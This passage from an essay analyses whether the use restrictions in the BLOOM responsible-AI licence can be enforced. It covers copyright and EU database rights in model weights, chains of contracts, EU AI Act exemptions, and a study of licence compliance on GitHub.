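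Some developers who did have a choice changed their minds. The Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open source licence and back. McDuff and colleagues take this as a sign that developers care about misuse but are unsure about clauses that no court has tested.

### Public bodies and the EU AI Act

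Public bodies also disagree. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise for digital regulation, prefers very open models but wants a "license which does not allow unethical usage", as McDuff and colleagues quote it. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre and two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the multilingual model Apertus in September 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows every use. Like BLOOM, Apertus was built with public computing and emphasises languages other than English.

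In the EU, the choice of licence can also have legal consequences. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers must keep documentation for the companies that build on their models and, on request, for the authorities. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that models under a "free and open-source license" may be exempt from some duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must notify the Commission and take safety measures. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) mentions a separate exemption for models developed for research.

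So the Act uses the licence as a test of openness, which Weinberg advises against. A model with a permissive licence and secret training data could have an easier time under the Act than one with a restrictive licence and public data. Digital4Planet, which advises on European projects, summarises the guidelines as requiring free access, public weights and architecture, and a "truly permissive" licence without a non-commercial clause. The BLOOM licence has no such clause and allows commercial use. But it is unclear whether a RAIL that forbids thirteen uses counts as a free and open-source licence under the Act, and a developer who plans to rely on the exemption shouldn't assume that it does.

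The provider has to comply, and LexBlog reports that the guidelines usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself. In a new project organised like BigScience, Hugging Face would probably be responsible for the documentation.

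## Can the use restrictions be enforced?

Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM into a writing assistant and sells access to it online. One customer uses it to write hundreds of abusive messages to a former colleague. Restriction 6 of the BLOOM licence forbids harassment. Mitchell imagined nearly the same case and said he didn't know whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the company would have to.

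Much of the uncertainty is about whether anyone owns BLOOM's weights. A property right such as copyright binds everybody, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If nobody owns the weights, BigScience can act only through its contract with the company and the company's contract with the customer.

### Finding a plaintiff

The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", some of whom worked for universities or companies that may own what they made. BigScience defined the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised, including anyone who "may have rights in the Model" or distributes it. The licence doesn't name a company, association or public agency that holds the rights for everyone. ScanCode, a public catalogue of licences, lists Hugging Face as the licence's owner, but that doesn't mean Hugging Face owns the model.

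Hugging Face still looks like the most likely plaintiff, because it coordinated the project and distributes the weights. A defendant would ask it to prove that the copyright owners had authorised it to grant the licence, so Hugging Face would have to identify those owners. That would be easy if the participants had signed their rights over to one body. Otherwise a court would have to decide how contributors in many countries share the rights. Within the EU, that depends mainly on each member state's law, according to the law firm Sidley Austin in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*.

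BigScience also left out a governing-law clause, so the parties could dispute which country's law applies. For copyright, courts generally apply the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. A claim over the same file could therefore succeed in one country and fail in another.

### Rights in the weights

American copyright protects human expression, and Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights probably don't qualify. The US Copyright Office requires a person to have exercised "creative control" over a work, so it often refuses to register material produced just by prompting a model. Training gives people about as little control over the individual weights. BigScience chose the texts, the architecture and the training settings, but a program calculated each of the 176 billion numbers. Weights are also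 functional, since a computer uses them to turn an input into an output, and American copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation.

Compiled software is the obvious counterexample, since courts protect it even though it too consists of numbers that no human typed. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights in any language. The distinction seems right, but there had been no test case on these licences when Henderson and Lemley wrote.

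BigScience could claim copyright in its selection of training texts instead. Henderson and Lemley think most developers select their data too automatically for this to work. BigScience might have a stronger claim, because participants chose many of the sources themselves. But a model rarely resembles its training data closely enough to count as a derivative work, and the BLOOM licence expressly excludes the data. Copyright in the software that runs the model doesn't help either, because BigScience put no use restrictions on that software.

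Even if a court recognised a copyright in the weights, breaching the licence wouldn't always infringe it. American courts treat a breach as infringement only if the broken term limits the copyright permission itself and relates to something that copyright controls, such as copying. BigScience made its permission "subject to" the licence's terms, which helps meet the first condition. But the ban on harassment concerns what people do with the text BLOOM generates, so a court might well treat it as an ordinary contractual promise.

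The defendant could also plead copyright misuse. Under this doctrine, courts refuse to enforce a copyright when its owner uses it to gain control the law didn't grant. In one leading case, a software company forbade its licensees to compete with it for 99 years. BigScience gains no market by banning harassment, so the defence looks weak. It would be stronger if BigScience tried to impose its restrictions on a separate model merely trained on BLOOM's output, since that model might contain nothing BigScience owns.

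European copyright law probably leads to the same result. Chambers calls copyright in weights "doubtful" because computation produces them rather than a person's creative choices. As of September 2026, the EU's Court of Justice had not established such a copyright. In *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), the French law firm Dreyfus denies that a trained model is a copyright work and recommends trade secrecy instead, an option BigScience gave up when it published the weights.

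The EU does have one right that the United States lacks. It protects databases in which someone has invested substantially, even if they aren't creative. Nuno Sousa e Silva argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a blog post of January 2024, that this right may cover weights and could give open licences "some teeth". His argument has to clear two hurdles:

- **A database must be a collection of independent items that people can access individually.** A single weight means nothing to a human reader. But the Court of Justice has accepted that a topographical map can be a database, and it asks whether the items have value for anyone interested in them, not just for a typical user.
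- **The investment must go into obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, not creating them.** Training looks like creation. Sousa e Silva replies that it collects and structures information that was already in the training data.

The second reply is weak, since the numbers in BLOOM's file didn't exist until Jean Zay calculated them. Sousa e Silva concedes that the requirement is hard to satisfy. Dreyfus rejects the idea that a model is a protected database, while Quintais (2025), in *Copyright the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, lists whether it is one among the key open questions.

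The database right would raise a further problem for BLOOM, because it belongs only to people and companies based in the EU who made the investment. The French state paid for the computing, but employers inside and outside the EU paid the wages. The investor with the best claim might be a French public body that had no part in writing the licence.

BigScience could not use any of these rights against the harasser in this example anyway. Copyright and the database right control copying and reuse, and a customer of an online service sends prompts and receives text without ever copying the weights. BigScience could use the rights only against the company, or against a harasser who had downloaded the model.

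### The chain of contracts

That leaves contract law, where each possible claim has its own difficulty:

| Claim | Contract between the two | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience against the company | The BLOOM licence, if the company accepted it | The company may have kept to it |
| BigScience against the customer | None | BigScience may have no property right to use instead |
| The company against the customer | The company's terms of service | The company may prefer to close the account |
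| The victim against the customer | None | The victim would need a right to enforce other people's contracts |

Whether the company accepted the licence depends on where it got the model. Most American courts hold people to online terms if they had reasonable notice of them. But Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly upload copies of open models with the licence changed or missing. A company that downloaded such a copy of BLOOM could say it never agreed to the original licence.

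If the company did accept the licence, it had to put the restrictions into its customers' contracts. If it did so, BigScience may have nothing to sue it for, because the licence doesn't clearly oblige it to do more. If it left them out, it broke the licence, but BigScience would struggle to show a financial loss because it gave BLOOM away. A court order to add the missing terms would be more useful than damages, though it would come too late for the victim.

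In the United States, federal copyright law can block a claim for breach of a valid contract. It overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, even when the material itself has no copyright. The website Genius, for example, transcribed song lyrics that it didn't own and forbade visitors to copy them. It sued Google for displaying its transcriptions, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law pre-empted the contract claim. Several other appeals courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, and nearly always enforce such contracts, reasoning that breach of contract involves an agreement, unlike copyright infringement.

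A ban on harassment should fare better in court than Genius's terms did, because it restricts a purpose rather than copying. Henderson and Lemley think that such highly specific restrictions may survive, while terms that stop people from training competing models probably won't. They expect vague terms to be harder to enforce. Sending someone hundreds of abusive messages is clearly harassment, but restriction 6 also forbids users to "disparage" others, which a truthful review of a bad restaurant arguably does. A lawyer writing for the software company Sonar points out that the criminal and product liability laws on these subjects typically run to hundreds of pages, and doubts that anyone can condense them to one page without covering both too much and too little.

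EU law leaves more room for contracts that restrict the use of unprotected material. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the EU's database rules don't stop the maker of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. But BigScience could enforce its license as a contract only against someone who had agreed to it, because under article 1199 of the French Civil Code, as in American law, a contract creates obligations only for its parties. In *AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible* (2023), an article that Henderson and Lemley cite, the lawyer Kate Downing pointed out that no contract links a model's owners to its later users.

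The victim may have one way around this, because both legal systems let outsiders enforce a contract if the parties meant to give them that right. Mitchell compares this to a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that bought Vizio televisions and sued the company for the source code of their software. The charity had not written the software or its licence, but argued that the licence was partly meant to benefit buyers. The BLOOM licence has no clause giving victims such a right.

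Mitchell proposes a stronger licence that would let people harmed by misuse enforce the restrictions themselves. It would also require companies that adapt a model to enforce the terms against their own customers and report suspected violations to the original developers, who could step in indirectly. The lawyer at Sonar also suggests letting third parties enforce the restrictions, and cites the Cryptographic Autonomy License as a precedent.

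These changes would help the victim, but a company can't report violations unless it looks for them. Downing objects that policing users requires surveillance. In the example, the company would have to read its customers' drafts, including love letters and medical notes, to find the few that are abusive. The only less intrusive option is to wait for complaints, but the victim may not know which service the harasser used.

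### Noticing a breach

Misuse of a downloaded model is even harder to notice. Downloading the weights gives BigScience no record of how they are used. BigScience reserved the right to restrict BLOOM remotely, but it has no way to do so on someone else's computer. Anyone can run the weights with different software, so a control built into the original program would be easy to remove. Abusive messages wouldn't reliably show which model had produced them, and a harasser is unlikely to attach the notice that restriction 5 requires.

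A company that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce use restrictions much more easily. When a developer used OpenAI's model to build an imitation of the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI banned the developer's account. In the harassment case, the company that adapted BLOOM could ban its customer without proving anything in court. BigScience couldn't, because the customer has no account with it.

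### What has happened so far

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over restrictions like these by late 2024. Stable Diffusion would have been an ideal test case. Its licences forbid harassment, and people had openly used versions of it to make intimate images of others without consent, but no private lawsuit followed. Meta came closest to legal action in March 2023, when it began sending copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

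A public authority did act in August 2024, when the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images. The city relied on California's unfair competition statute and asked for civil penalties and a court order. It didn't have to show who owned the models or whether the operators had accepted a licence. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid rather than count on developers to do it by contract.

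Other evidence concerns whether the restrictions stay attached to a model at all. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licence tags of 1.6 million models but followed only popular ones, those with more than 20 likes, into finished software. They searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, for Python files that named one of these models, then checked that the program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 software projects. They used a scanning tool to identify the projects' licences and a set of rules to flag conflicts with the models' licences.

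The rules flagged 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. Licences with use restrictions were categorised as machine-learning licences. Among links from models with such a licence, only 0.4% led to a project with the same kind of licence. Jewitt and colleagues call this "systemic non-compliance".

That description is too strong, at least for a licence like BLOOM's. The licence on a project normally covers the project's own code. A program that downloads BLOOM from Hugging Face whenever it runs contains no weights. Its developer can release it under the MIT licence without relicensing BLOOM, and probably isn't distributing BLOOM. Jewitt and colleagues accept that the code can have a different licence, but their rules require the project to include the model's terms as well.

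This choice accounts for most of the result. Projects that put a permissive licence on top of a machine-learning one make up 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts, and without them the rate would be 5.3%. The European Commission's compatibility table, which has no rules for machine-learning licences, gives 3.2%. The study still shows that people who find an AI application on GitHub will rarely see the model's restrictions among its licence files, and users can't follow restrictions they haven't been shown. It doesn't show that a third of these links break the law.

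### What the restrictions can still do

Like Contractor and colleagues, Mitchell expects some people to comply without a lawsuit. He thinks a credible legal threat deters surprisingly well, at least among people who read the terms and have something to lose. The lawyer at Sonar thinks the ban on medical advice will probably have some effect, because hospitals and makers of medical devices have large compliance teams, but that the ban on harassment will probably have none, because serial harassers don't read licence agreements.

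The licence's restrictions work best as a deterrent on careful organisations. A hospital group that wants to summarise patient notes may drop its project on a lawyer's advice, while someone using the model for harassment carries on. Good drafting therefore matters a great deal, and BLOOM's medical clause is one of the broadest in the licence. Henderson and Lemley consider blanket bans on medical uses arguably harmful to society if they become widespread.

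The restrictions also give websites that host models a reason to remove one whose page advertises a forbidden use, and a published rule to cite if the uploader complains. A website can do this without holding copyright in the weights because it controls its own servers. Hugging Face, for example, can remove the copies it hosts but not copies elsewhere.

In *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*, the RAIL Initiative, like Muñoz Ferrandis, says it expects its licences to help build norms. Henderson and Lemley note that developers could also use contracts to forbid some kinds of hate speech and disinformation that the US Constitution keeps legislators from banning, if courts enforced the terms.

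Norms need wording that people recognise, which is one argument for standard clauses and for project 2840 on responsible AI licensing, run by the engineering association IEEE. McDuff and colleagues also want tools that track whether people follow the restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that does part of this. It detects licence conflicts and could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and software projects. Such a tool could warn the company in the example that its terms omitted BigScience's restrictions. But it compares documents, so it couldn't detect the abusive messages.

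California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to enforce a licence term. They must build hidden labels into AI-generated content and contractually require licensees to keep the labelling function working. A developer who learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This approach requires a revocable licence, but BigScience made BLOOM's copyright licence irrevocable.
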